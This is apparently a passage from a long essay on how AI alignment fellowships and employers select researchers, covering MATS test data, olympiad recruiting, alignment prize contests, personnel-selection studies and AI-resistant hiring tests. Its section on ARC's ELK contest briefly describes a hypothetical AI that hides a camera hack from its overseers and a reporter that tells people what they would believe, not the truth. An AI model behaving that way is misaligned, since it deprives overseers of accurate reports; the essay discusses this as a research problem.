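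Cheating is a more immediate concern. The people who cheated had almost the same average score as the best honest group, so AI-assisted answers were graded as if they showed excellent taste. MATS caught 24 people, and any it missed would be among the high scorers. Take-home exercises may soon measure mainly whether applicants follow the rules.

### Fourteen applicants with high coding scores

The strongest evidence for the coding test comes from a special route into stage 3. In summer 2026, MATS advanced 14 people whose composites were too low to advance normally but whose coding scores were in the top 10%. Streams ranked five of them. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares them with the 14 people who advanced normally with the lowest composites, none of whom were ranked. MATS concludes that the route added clear value.

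But the comparison isn't fair. On a scale from 0 to 4, the people with high coding scores had an average composite of 2.55, slightly above the average for all empirical applicants at stage 3, while the comparison group averaged 0.06. Even the applicants MATS rejected at stage 2 averaged 1.78, so the comparison group can't really be people who had only just passed. Perhaps they came in through other tracks and the empirical composite meant little for them.

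A better comparison for the 14 is everyone in the empirical track at stage 3, of whom streams ranked 19%. At that rate, five or more out of 14 would be ranked by chance about one time in ten. The special route therefore did at least respectably, but the sample is far too small to show that it found talent the composite had missed. Ranking also happens before the fellowship, so it has the same limitation as the admission figures for earlier cohorts.

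An outside test gives slightly more direct evidence. 87 applicants completed a five-hour research-engineering task for a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found that scores on this task had a correlation of 0.15 with CodeSignal scores and 0.05 with the composite. The interval for CodeSignal runs from −0.08 to 0.36, so a useful relationship is possible. Even so, predicting one engineering test from another is much easier than predicting research.

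### Where the summaries and the tables disagree

The written summaries don't always match the tables beneath them. Some of the differences affect the advice.

| Subject | Summary | Table |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of coding scores for admission to cohort 8 | about 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Variation in ratings that application features account for | under 25% | 8%, 34% and 26% |
| Fellows in the publication models | about 50 to 80 per cohort | 21 to 87 |
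| Fellows with ratings of 8 or more | 25% to 35% per cohort | 22% to 40% |
| Policy writing test | ranked applicants scored visibly higher | identical averages and medians |
| Finalists in the lowest tenths by composite | almost never ranked | 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% ranked, from the bottom up |

The last row matters most. *MATS fellow selection* recommends excluding everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile of stage 3 applicants. The table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* puts 32 of the 130 people whom streams ranked in the bottom 30%, so even the lower cut-off would have excluded about a quarter of the applicants mentors wanted. Some of them may have come through special routes such as Nanda's separate admissions process, but a strict cut-off would need an exception for those routes.

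*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* concludes that quality was stable, but the table shows that cohort 9 had both the highest average rating and the largest share of fellows rated 8 or higher. That was the first cohort for which MATS added some central review. Its mentors may have rated more generously, so the table isn't good evidence that central review helped, but it doesn't show that the review made no difference.

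None of these errors changes the coding test's correlations with ratings, which are the main evidence for dropping it.

### Is dropping the test good advice?

MATS advises dropping the test or giving it less weight. Giving it less weight is well supported, but whether to drop it altogether depends on how much time and money it takes. Suppose the rest of the application predicts performance with a validity of 0.40, and the coding test adds independent information with a validity of 0.11. With the right weights, the two together would have a validity of √(0.40² + 0.11²), or about 0.415.

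MATS makes offers to about 6% of applicants, and the top 6% on any score would average about two standard deviations above the mean. Adding the coding test would therefore improve the average fellow's performance by 2 × 0.015, or 0.03 standard deviations. If the test's validity were 0.23, the improvement would be 0.12 standard deviations. The real gain would be smaller in both cases, because the application already covers some of what the test measures.

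If all 1,592 empirical applicants who passed stage 1 took a 90-minute test, they would spend about 2,400 hours on it in total. That much time is hard to justify at the lower estimate but defensible at the higher one. In the summer 2026 data, adding the coding score to the composite raised the AUC for ranking by only 0.01.

A coding test could still be useful for some streams. *MATS fellow selection* reports that streams working on AI control and oversight favour software engineering, while interpretability streams favour mathematics and research skill. A stream that needs someone to build experimental software could set a coding test for its own finalists. It might also use a pass mark to check that fellows can program at all, without treating a score of 590 as better than 540.

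Better evidence would be easy to collect. MATS could give applicants the test and hide the scores from everyone who makes admissions decisions. The scores would then be linked to admission only through other evidence that correlates with them, such as experience, so the correlation between scores and later ratings would be much easier to interpret.

MATS still uses timed tests. In its advice to applicants, MATS describes a 20-minute reasoning test covering numbers, probability and spatial reasoning, and a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for those who reach the empirical work test. MATS says the application for the programme starting in January 2027 also includes a 20-minute reasoning test.

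### How far this applies to olympiads

A coding test is only a partial stand-in for an olympiad. Much of the difficulty in the CodeSignal test is writing a specified program quickly and cleanly, whereas an olympiad contestant has to work out how to solve the problem. Olympiad contestants also spend years preparing, so a medal is evidence of persistence and interest as well as ability, while a high coding score may reflect ordinary programming experience.

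The two studies also measured different outcomes. Agarwal and Gaule counted papers and citations over whole careers in mathematics, while MATS asked mentors to rate fellows after about three months. The weak results for CodeSignal could mean that doing well in contests doesn't predict success in alignment research, that doing well on this kind of coding test doesn't, or that nobody can predict a mentor's rating very well. The last explanation is quite likely, because most other application features also predicted the ratings poorly.

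MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calculated which weights would have best predicted the streams' rankings in summer 2026. Mathematics got 23% of the weight, compared with 7% in the actual composite, and machine learning engineering got none. Mentors therefore seem to value signs of mathematical ability more than MATS had assumed, which could favour olympiad medallists. But mentors again made these choices before the fellowship. On the five-hour task from Anthropic and OpenAI, applicants with higher mathematics grades did slightly worse, though the correlation of −0.17 could easily be due to chance.

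## What happened when the alignment field recruited through olympiads and prize contests?

Alignment organisations have looked for researchers among olympiad medallists since at least 2012, and have also run prize contests on alignment problems. Between 2016 and 2024, funders gave over $16 million to summer programmes for gifted students. Several contest winners kept working on alignment, but many were already doing so before the contests. Nobody seems to have compared the careers of people these programmes accepted with those of similar people they rejected, so it isn't clear from this history how well either kind of contest selects researchers.

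### Medallists for a "Friendly AI" team

In June 2012 the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a plan to build a team that would design "Friendly AI", an early name for AI with goals that suit humanity. Members had to be trustworthy, deeply committed to reducing the risks of AI, and good enough at mathematics to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), because they would need to invent a lot of new mathematics. The institute suspected that almost nobody met all these conditions and planned to train some people itself. In another discussion, someone choosing the team said that the professional skills it needed didn't exist yet, so talent and speed of learning were the best available evidence about candidates.

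Some readers doubted the plan. One had won a medal at an international science olympiad after handing in an unfinished first-round assignment, and thought the questions had been quite easy. Others pointed out that many capable people never enter contests, and that medallists have spent years training on artificial problems instead of learning to do research. An IMO gold medallist wrote that in 20 years nobody had got in touch to offer a project that needed mathematical talent.

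A defender of selecting people through competitions asked for a better sign of raw mathematical ability than the IMO, the Putnam or a perfect SAT mathematics score at an early age. Someone suggested original research. Another person objected that few teenagers get the chance to do research, and that when their research is good, a supervisor has often picked the problem and guided the work. Judges of the Science Talent Search face the same difficulty. Olympiads, however, don't test the choice of problem at all.

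Another reader warned that teenagers would need five to ten years of study before they could do basic research. The answer was that the institute could use those years to interest them in rationality and the risks of AI. On this view, a contest is mainly useful for meeting clever people early and doesn't have to identify the best researchers.

### Summer camps for gifted students

The institute explained its outreach in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012). It wanted young people because they were more open to radical ideas, less settled in their careers and, it believed, better at inventing mathematics. The third reason was doubtful. A commenter found a 1988 review in which mathematicians' output peaked around age 30 but the average quality of their contributions didn't change with age, and then remembered other studies in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive.

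The main project was SPARC, a free summer programme on rationality for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability. It cost roughly $30,000 to run and had no classes on the risks of AI. The organisers relied heavily on contest results to screen students, partly because SPARC's instructors knew the contest community and had credibility there. They filled the places by sending invitations to people they wanted.

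One commenter asked whether SPARC would be more effective than established mathematics camps. The institute asked what measure of effectiveness the commenter had in mind. The commenter wasn't sure, and neither of them chose one.

SPARC later got most of its known funding from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* describes a grant of $304,000 for 2016 and 2017. Open Philanthropy then gave $560,000 over two years, hoping that students would become more aware of effective altruism and have more positive impact. Good Ventures' *SPARC — General Support* lists a final "exit grant" of $180,000 in August 2024.

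A European version began in 2016 as EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot. Open Philanthropy set aside $120,000 for it in *Center for Applied Rationality general support*. The Center for Applied Rationality ran both programmes at the time and particularly wanted more people to work on the risks of advanced AI. The pilot became the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a two-week workshop for about 40 mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality* puts the cost at $340,000 over two years, or about $4,250 per student if there was one workshop a year.

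ESPR then grew quickly. Open Philanthropy gave it $510,000 in 2019 and $4.7 million in 2022, partly for a London residency for former students. ESPR says another funder, Carina Initiatives, now pays for the camps.

The grant descriptions mostly explain what the funder expected to happen, and don't report how many former students went into alignment or how good their research was. *European Summer Program on Rationality* mentions IMO gold medallists among past participants, but they won their medals for mathematical ability, so this is evidence of whom the program attracted rather than what it achieved.

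### A novel for olympiad winners

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel about Harry as a keen young scientist, was one of the Singularity Institute's best recruiting tools. In April 2019 the managers of the *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), which makes grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects, recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies to winners of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad.

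A critic objected that the book has little explicitly to do with effective altruism, and that several introductions to the subject were more relevant and cost much less than $43 a copy. At that price, $28,000 would buy about 650 books. A defender of the grant replied that getting the winners to join the effective altruism community mattered much less than helping them think. Another critic agreed that the books might do some good but saw no evidence that they were the most cost-effective choice.

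The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had the final say, did not approve the grant, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). The sum was about what MATS now spends on one summer fellow's stipend and computing, so the books would have been good value if they had led even one more person to do good alignment research. But without a plan to follow up the winners, the fund would probably never have known whether the books had that effect.

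### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship, which began in 2022, cost more and chose people differently. By July 2022 it had received $5 million each from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, according to *Atlas Fellowship*. High-school students anywhere in the world could apply for a scholarship and a free 11-day programme. The scholarship was worth $50,000 in the first year and $10,000 in the second, according to each year's announcement, both titled *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. The core programme covered reasoning, markets and mathematical modelling, with the risks of advanced AI as an optional subject.

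Atlas didn't rely on medals. Lumiere Education, a company that advises students, reports that the selectors looked for analytical thinking and "fresh and weird arguments", and accepted 128 of more than 7,000 applicants. One applicant found that the questions took more real thought than most scholarship applications. Such questions might come closer to testing research taste than an olympiad, though judges can easily mistake an unusual argument for a good one.

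Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc* counts 106 students at five programmes in 2022. If each received $50,000, the scholarships alone cost $5.3 million. Impala lists better analytical ability and greater confidence among the results but gives no measurements. A former fellow was more concrete, saying that the scholarship made it possible to consider working abroad for a year at a company that might improve the world.

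The Atlas Fellowship announced in November 2023 that it was closing. In a farewell letter on its website, a co-founder wrote hopefully about the fellows' future work on large problems. Atlas had 7,000 applications on file, so it was unusually well placed to check whether its selectors had chosen well. It could have asked the fellows and a few hundred of the strongest rejected applicants what they were doing five years later.

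### The AI Alignment Prize

One reader in the discussion of the Friendly AI team suggested giving outsiders some safe problems and inviting those who did best to work on the rest. The field later tried contests of this kind, where, unlike in olympiads, nobody knows the answers in advance.

*Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, paid for the prize and made the final decisions. Entries could address any part of the subject, so entrants had to choose their own problem. That makes the prize a much better test of taste than an olympiad, although the result depended on Christiano's opinion of what mattered.

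| Entry period | Entries | Prizes | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The prizes across the rounds add up to $60,000, although *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000. The number of entries fell by three quarters even though the prize money per entry rose from about $375 to $2,000, so worsening odds can't explain the decline. A new rule in the last round limited each person to one entry, which may explain part of it.

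The prizes went mostly to people whom research organisations had already recruited. The 17 prizes were split among 14 people, and Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, both at MIRI, each won or shared three. *AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) describes four of the six first-round winners as members of research organisations. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave four of the five prizes to people at such organisations.

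Alex Turner was a partial exception. He won second prize in the round that Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) judged that summer, for work on how to stop an AI from causing unwanted side effects. He was then a student with a research project on designing molecules. He wrote that the core idea came within an hour of reading about the problem, and that he spent five to ten hours a week on it for the next few months. But he had developed the idea for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, and he had already completed an internship there when he shared first place in the final round (CHAI, 2019). Three months later the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 for his thesis research. He clearly stayed in the field, but he might well have done so without the prize.

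The prize led to some work that might not otherwise have appeared. Garrabrant said that his first winning essay had sat in his drafts for months, one-fifth written, and that finishing it got him writing in public. Kosoy said that without the prize she would probably have written the essay that won the third round later or not at all. When a reader complained about rewarding a 67-page paper that was already under way, Christiano replied that he wanted good alignment researchers to have plenty of money, whether or not the prize had caused their work.

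*AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019) announced that the contest was ending because participation kept falling. In the comments, some people said the winning entries had looked too polished to compete with. One of the organisers came to think that beginners need gradual rewards and mentoring more than a single high-stakes prize. Turner suggested surveying the applicants. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month, but a commenter who later looked for the write-up couldn't find it.

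### A diamond in a vault

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano led at the time, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow, and people check on the diamond through a camera. The AI might choose a plan that lets a thief take the diamond while a hacked camera still shows it in place. To predict what the camera will show, the AI must in some sense know about the hack. Contestants had to find a way to train a "reporter" that truthfully answers questions about what the AI knows. But people can only reward answers that look right to them, so a reporter that learns to say what a person would believe scores as well in training as a truthful one.

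ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a contest in which contestants proposed training methods and ARC looked for counterexamples, meaning possible situations in which a method would fail. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had already listed, even if ARC could think of a new one.

Sam Marks, for example, suggested penalising a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world has hardly changed. A thief might put a screen with a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames, a reporter that copies human beliefs suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while a truthful one still answers "stolen". ARC replied that the AI might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change with a huge effect on the meaning. A truthful reporter's answers would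 then jump as well.

The task required contestants to explore without knowing whether a solution existed and to look for flaws in their own ideas. But ARC chose the problem and decided what counted as progress, so the contest tested only part of research taste.

### Did ARC find researchers?

Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote that the ELK contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires". In the discussion of Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), an ARC employee suggested as a rule of thumb that a newcomer with a degree in mathematics or computer science might be a fairly good fit for alignment research if they could produce a decent proposal after about 30 hours, including time to understand the problem. The employee added that failing to do so wouldn't show that someone was a poor fit.

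Karnofsky, who has almost no formal technical education, spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest and produced proposals that would have won $15,000 if board members had been eligible. This counts in the contest's favour if the aim was to look past credentials. However, he had already discussed alignment at length with Christiano, so familiarity with ARC's thinking probably helped.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 for eight winners, though it names only seven people, one of them twice. For the whole contest, ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 awarded, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. ARC had offered up to $50,000 for an especially promising new idea, but nobody won more than $20,000 for a single proposal. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered. ARC also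 warned that its standards had shifted slightly during the contest, and that failing to win a prize did not consistently mean a proposal was weak.

ARC had two researchers at the time and announced that it wanted to hire one or two more in early 2022. In its account of the results, ARC didn't say whether it hired any of the winners. Some of ARC's later research posts are by an author called Jacob, probably Jacob Hilton, who won prizes in the first round. Abram Demski and John Maxwell won prizes in both this contest and the AI Alignment Prize, so they had been working on alignment for at least three years.

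The contest may have brought in more people through the interest it created than through its prizes. One participant remembered weekend retreats about the problem and guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with it. That participant invited a friend to Berkeley to work on it. The friend stayed, learned technical alignment research and became a research resident at Anthropic, but isn't on ARC's list of prizewinners. The participant also worried that so much attention to one problem had left people thinking less independently, which would harm a field that needs people to find new problems.

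A later contest tied the prize more directly to a job. *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* offered $50,000 for the best contribution to Kosoy's research programme by October 2023, and said winners might be offered a research post. This seems a sensible way to hire for an existing programme, since entrants do the kind of work the job involves, but it is weaker evidence of whether the winner could start a new one.

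### Why a list of successful medallists isn't enough

Like the lists of famous Putnam Fellows, a list of alignment researchers who won olympiad medals has no comparison group, so it can't show whether medals predict good research. Recruiters sought out medallists, so we'd expect to find many of them in the field even if medals predicted nothing. Suppose a programme admits 80 medallists and 20 other people, and one in ten of each group becomes a good researcher. Eight of the ten good researchers will be medallists, even though medallists were no more likely to succeed than the others.

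The prize contests have the same gap. Neither ARC nor the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize seem to have published a comparison of what winners and unsuccessful entrants did next, which would show whether the judges' decisions predicted later work. ARC could still make one, since it has the 197 proposals and several years have passed. SPARC's first students are now around 30, old enough for someone to compare their research records with those of equally strong contestants who never attended.

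## Do other selection methods predict research performance better?

Some probably do, but most of the evidence comes from ordinary jobs. Across many occupations, structured interviews predict performance better than general ability tests. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. Studies of trainee researchers have mostly found that nothing in an application predicts research performance well, but they covered only people already admitted to a programme.

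### What works for ordinary jobs

Personnel psychologists long relied on a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which gave the best selection methods validities above 0.50. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evidence again and lowered many of the estimates by 0.10 to 0.20.

| Selection method | 1998 validity | 2022 validity | Main reason for the change |
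|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | newer data, and no correction based on assumed range restriction |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | newer data, and no correction based on assumed range restriction |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | newer data |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | smaller correction for range restriction |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | smaller correction for range restriction |
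| Work experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | newer data, on experience before hiring |

These figures are corrected for noise in the measure of job performance, usually a supervisor's rating, but the validity of 0.28 for IMO scores is not. Without the correction, the validities would be about 0.33 for structured interviews, 0.26 for work samples and 0.24 for ability tests. So IMO scores predict mathematical output about as well as these methods predict performance in ordinary jobs.

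Sackett and colleagues note that the four strongest predictors are all specific to the job. They are the first three methods in the table and questionnaires about a candidate's past, scored by which answers have correlated with good performance. This is a reason to prefer tests that resemble research over general puzzles. But work samples and knowledge tests suit people who already have some training, and a fellowship may want promising beginners.

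Validity also varies a lot across settings. Structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so about one employer in ten would get a validity below 0.18. A fellowship can't assume that its own interviews reach the average.

### Why the estimates fell

The dispute about ability tests concerns range restriction. If an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, the hires' scores are only 60% as spread out as the applicants' scores. Researchers who have data only on the hires should then multiply a small observed correlation by about 1.67 to estimate the correlation among all applicants.

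In most studies of a hiring test, the company didn't use the test to choose whom to hire. Researchers often give it to existing employees whom the company hired in some other way, such as by interview. Sackett and colleagues calculate that these employees' scores normally vary at least 90% as much as applicants' scores, so the correction for their narrower range should be small. Earlier researchers had applied the same large correction to these studies as to studies of people hired for their test scores.

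The average correlation between ability tests and performance ratings was 0.24 before any correction and 0.31 after correcting for noise in the ratings. Sackett and colleagues keep 0.31 as their estimate because they lack the data for a trustworthy correction for range restriction. Even the most generous alternative assumptions they tried gave only 0.36.

Critics object that the new estimates depend on too many subjective decisions. The 0.31 figure could also be too low, because the small correction assumes that whatever else the employer selected for affects performance only through the ability the test measures. Suppose instead that a company hires the best 30% of applicants on an overall judgement that correlates 0.5 with both test scores and later performance. A test with a validity of 0.40 among applicants would then correlate only 0.26 with performance among employees, even though the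 spread of test scores had shrunk by just 10%. The same collider bias made the MATS coding scores hard to interpret.

### What a better predictor buys

If scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% of applicants score about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on average. Multiplying that figure by the test's validity gives their expected performance. Fellows admitted this way would therefore perform, on average, 0.35 standard deviations better than the average applicant if the test's validity is 0.2, and 0.70 better if it is 0.4.

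In a cohort of 120 fellows chosen at random, about 12 would be in the top tenth of applicants by later performance. Selecting with a test of validity 0.2 would raise that to about 21, and a validity of 0.4 would raise it to about 32. Even with the better test, most fellows would come from outside the top tenth.

Two modest predictors can do as well as one very good one if they measure different things. Suppose two uncorrelated predictors have validities of 0.3 and 0.4. The first accounts for 9% of the variation in performance and the second for 16%. With the right weights, they account for 25% together, so their combined validity is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5. People in the top 10% on the combined score would then perform an average of 0.88 standard deviations above the mean.

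Most of that benefit disappears if the predictors overlap. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the combined validity is 0.42, barely better than the second predictor alone. Sackett and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.30 between ability tests and structured interviews. At that correlation, and on their validity figures, adding an ability test to a structured interview would raise validity from 0.42 to 0.46. A fellowship that already has a good technical interview should therefore expect a second technical test to add little, and a measure of something else to add more.

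### Choosing physician-scientists

American MD-PhD programmes train doctors to do research, and they face much the same selection problem as an alignment fellowship. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) examined 4,659 graduates of 80 programmes. College grades, Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) scores and the number of years between college and the programme did not predict, separately or together, who would later spend at least half their working time on research.

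A second dataset covered 593 students at two medical schools and included the admissions committees' overall scores, which took account of essays, references and interviews. Those scores didn't help predict how many papers students published during their doctorates, or which students would leave before earning both degrees, as 70 did. Brass and colleagues think publications probably depend more on the supervisor and the project, and MATS suspects the same of its mentors' ratings.

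"Did not predict" here means an AUC below 0.70, which Brass and colleagues treated as the minimum for acceptable prediction. A test with a validity of 0.40 would separate the better half of a group from the worse half with an AUC of only about 0.68, so even a test that would be very useful to a fellowship could miss that standard.

Both datasets also include only students who were admitted. About 1,800 people apply to these programmes each year and 700 enrol, and a student admitted with a low MCAT score presumably had other strengths. Brass and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to future applicants. The same caution applies to an organiser's report that application scores for a student effective altruism fellowship weren't predictive, though range restriction is a weaker explanation for the two spring cohorts because the fellowship admitted most applicants to them.

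An earlier study of MD-PhD students at Vanderbilt University, *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, had a similar result. MCAT scores didn't predict students' graduate grades, number of publications, time to finish the doctorate or first independent job. This study also included only enrolled students. They had entered over a 40-year period and taken three versions of the test, so the researchers had to analyse the students who took each version separately.

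The share of their time that people spend on research depends on what they want from life as well as how good they are at research, so these studies count a gifted scientist who opens a private practice as a failure. Among 255 graduates in the smaller dataset, even the papers they had written as students didn't help predict who would end up in a research-oriented workplace. The studies are therefore good evidence that committees can't predict careers from grades and test scores, but weaker evidence about the quality of anyone's research. They also didn't test a work sample.

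### Nanda's long task and five-week trial

Neel Nanda's admissions process for his MATS stream is closer to research than any of these measures. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they choose. They can take up to two more hours to write a summary. Nanda looks for technical skill, scepticism about the evidence, and a result that teaches him something. He encourages applicants to use AI because he wants to see how they would work with the tools they would have as researchers.

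About 32 people then enter a paid online trial. They prepare part-time for three weeks and work full-time in pairs on a research project for two weeks. Nanda chooses about eight for the main programme, largely based on those projects. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes the same five-week phase, with about 32 places, for the summer 2026 round.

A five-week research trial tests several parts of taste that a coding test leaves out, including how people choose a problem and whether they drop a failing idea. It's too short to show whether the problem was worth years of work.

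Nanda's evidence that the process works is encouraging but incomplete. Five of the eight people he picked in one cohort had little interpretability experience, and some of them had done notable research by the middle of the programme. Nearly all his recent fellows have published at a leading conference. But Nanda supervises their papers and contributes his own judgement, so their success is partly due to him. He also describes his assessments as very noisy.

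Personnel research doesn't supply the missing evidence. Schmidt and Hunter gave job try-outs a validity of 0.44, but Sackett and colleagues set that figure aside because it came from an old technical report on the petroleum industry that had almost no detail about how the figure was obtained.

Nanda could get much better evidence by comparing the people chosen with those who narrowly missed a place. In one cohort, five of the people who did only the trial found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten of that trial-only group turn their projects into papers. If the eight chosen later did no better independent research than the others, the final cut would add little. He would need several cohorts, since eight people are too few to show a moderate difference.

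### What MATS and Anthropic ask for

MATS told applicants for its autumn 2026 programme that applying takes one to two hours, which was true only of the first form. Applicants who advanced had much more to do, and one who was accepted spent 35 to 40 hours altogether. That applicant spent about four hours on two tests, one of coding and one of research taste, 20 to 25 hours on written answers for nine streams, and about ten hours preparing for a 25-minute interview. The applicant thought 24 hours would be enough for someone who applied to fewer streams.

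The case also illustrates how noisy selection is. The applicant scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently near the bottom of the range, and eight of the nine streams rejected the application. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, made an offer. All nine decisions could have been reasonable, since different streams want different people, but a single rejection from a mentor is weak evidence that someone can't do research.

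MATS doesn't let applicants use language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it. It monitors for this and may disqualify people who break the rule. As evidence of success, MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. We can't tell from this how well the selection works without the same figure for strong applicants it rejected. The autumn programme ended on 4 December 2026, so MATS should soon be able to compare results from its newer tests with mentors' ratings.

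The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do safety research for four months under the company's researchers. Anthropic says the application includes a reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion, but doesn't say how long these take in total. An anonymous candidate in Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025) reported a four-question, 90-minute CodeSignal test and said that clean code didn't matter. Another candidate, in Exponent's *Anthropic Machine Learning Engineer Interview Guide*, described early rounds that tested coding speed and a final round of debugging a language model's code without AI help. These are two people's recollections, and the process may have changed.

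Constellation, which manages applications for Anthropic's programme, also runs the Astra fellowship. One applicant's diary, in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, records 17.5 hours spent on Astra's process, including a seven-hour work test and the five-hour research assessment.

Anthropic's general rules on AI use for job candidates are stricter than Nanda's. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks candidates to write their own first drafts, which they may then polish with AI. They may not use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless told otherwise. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously banned AI from the whole process.

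Anthropic says that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from the fellowship. An earlier figure was higher, at over 80%, perhaps because the newer one includes fellows who haven't had time to publish. Both rates are good, but Anthropic's researchers lead the projects, so a published paper is better evidence that a fellow can carry out research than that they can choose good projects. If the programme is mainly meant to find people who can carry out its mentors' ideas, testing coding speed is reasonable.

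### A take-home test that AI kept beating

Tristan Hume, who works on making Anthropic's models run faster, designed a take-home test for engineers in his field. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated AI chip, and they could use AI. Hume explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how he had to replace the test because of successive Claude models.

By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, made that the test's new starting point, and cut the time limit to two hours. The second version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score within the time limit.

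Colleagues suggested banning AI, but Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted candidates to work as they would on the job. He also considered asking candidates to beat Claude by a wide margin, but they usually spend half of a two-hour test understanding the problem. By then Claude would be far ahead, and a candidate's best strategy might be to just watch it work.

He next tried a difficult problem from his own work, but Claude solved that too, probably because many engineers had written about similar ones. So he turned to puzzles that use a tiny, very unusual set of instructions, which Claude would have learned little about. He was sorry to lose the realism of the first test, and wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have".

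This makes the test more like an olympiad. Each puzzle is new, short and precisely stated, with a score that a computer can check. Candidates still have to decide whether to build their own debugging tools, so the test still requires some practical judgement. But in the personnel research, job-specific methods predict performance best, so a test made less like the job to keep it hard for AI may predict job performance less well.

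As evidence for the original test, Hume reports that the top scorer in the first batch quickly became very useful, and that several of his best engineers came straight from university with little on their CVs. For the puzzles, he says early scores fit well with the quality of candidates' past work. More than 1,000 people took the original test, but Anthropic could only observe the later performance of those it hired. The hires were also performance engineers, and writing fast code is much of that job. Anthropic has released stronger models since Hume wrote, so models may now be able to beat the puzzles too.

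Programmes can respond to candidates' use of AI in three main ways, and each changes what they measure. If they allow AI, they measure how well candidates work with it, but candidates' results differ less when the model can do the whole task alone. Banning AI in take-home tasks rewards undetected cheating, as the MATS taste exercise showed. Supervised tests avoid that problem but have to be short, which makes them less like research.

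Nanda's task may remain a better test than most because applicants choose the question and have to defend their findings, but an AI system can now suggest a question, run the experiments and write the report. Asking applicants in a short live conversation why they dropped one idea and trusted a particular result would make it harder for them to submit work they don't understand.

### Who can spare the time?

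If all 2,200 applicants to a MATS round did a 12-hour task, they would spend a total of 26,400 hours on it, or about 13 years of full-time work. Most of them would get only practice in return. A better plan is to use a short screen to choose perhaps 200 people and give only them the long task, which would take 2,400 hours in total. The short screen would reject some good applicants, so it should set a low bar.

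Long tasks favour people with free time. The successful MATS applicant had about a week for the second stage, which took 24 to 29 hours. A student on holiday can fit that in much more easily than a parent with a full-time job. Nanda says his 12-hour task is useful practice whatever the outcome, and some rejected applicants have told him they enjoyed it, but this doesn't help people who can't find 12 hours.

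Paying people for the work and giving them a longer window to complete it would help. Paying 200 people $50 an hour for a 12-hour task would cost $120,000, just under 4% of the $3.2 million that stipends and computing would cost for 120 fellows at the summer 2026 rates. MATS already plans to offer a paid work test to some shortlisted applicants for its separate residency.

Short tests have fairness problems of their own. Brass and colleagues note that MCAT scores rise with family income, and how much olympiad training someone gets also depends on where they grow up. In the United States, average scores on ability tests differ between Black and white applicants, so employers who give these tests a lot of weight hire fewer Black people. Employers have long believed that giving the tests less weight would make hiring much less accurate. Berry, Lievens and colleagues revisit that trade-off in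 *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* because of the lower validity estimate. In the earlier example, dropping the ability test and keeping the structured interview would lower performance by only about 0.07 standard deviations per person admitted.

### Whose taste does the test measure?

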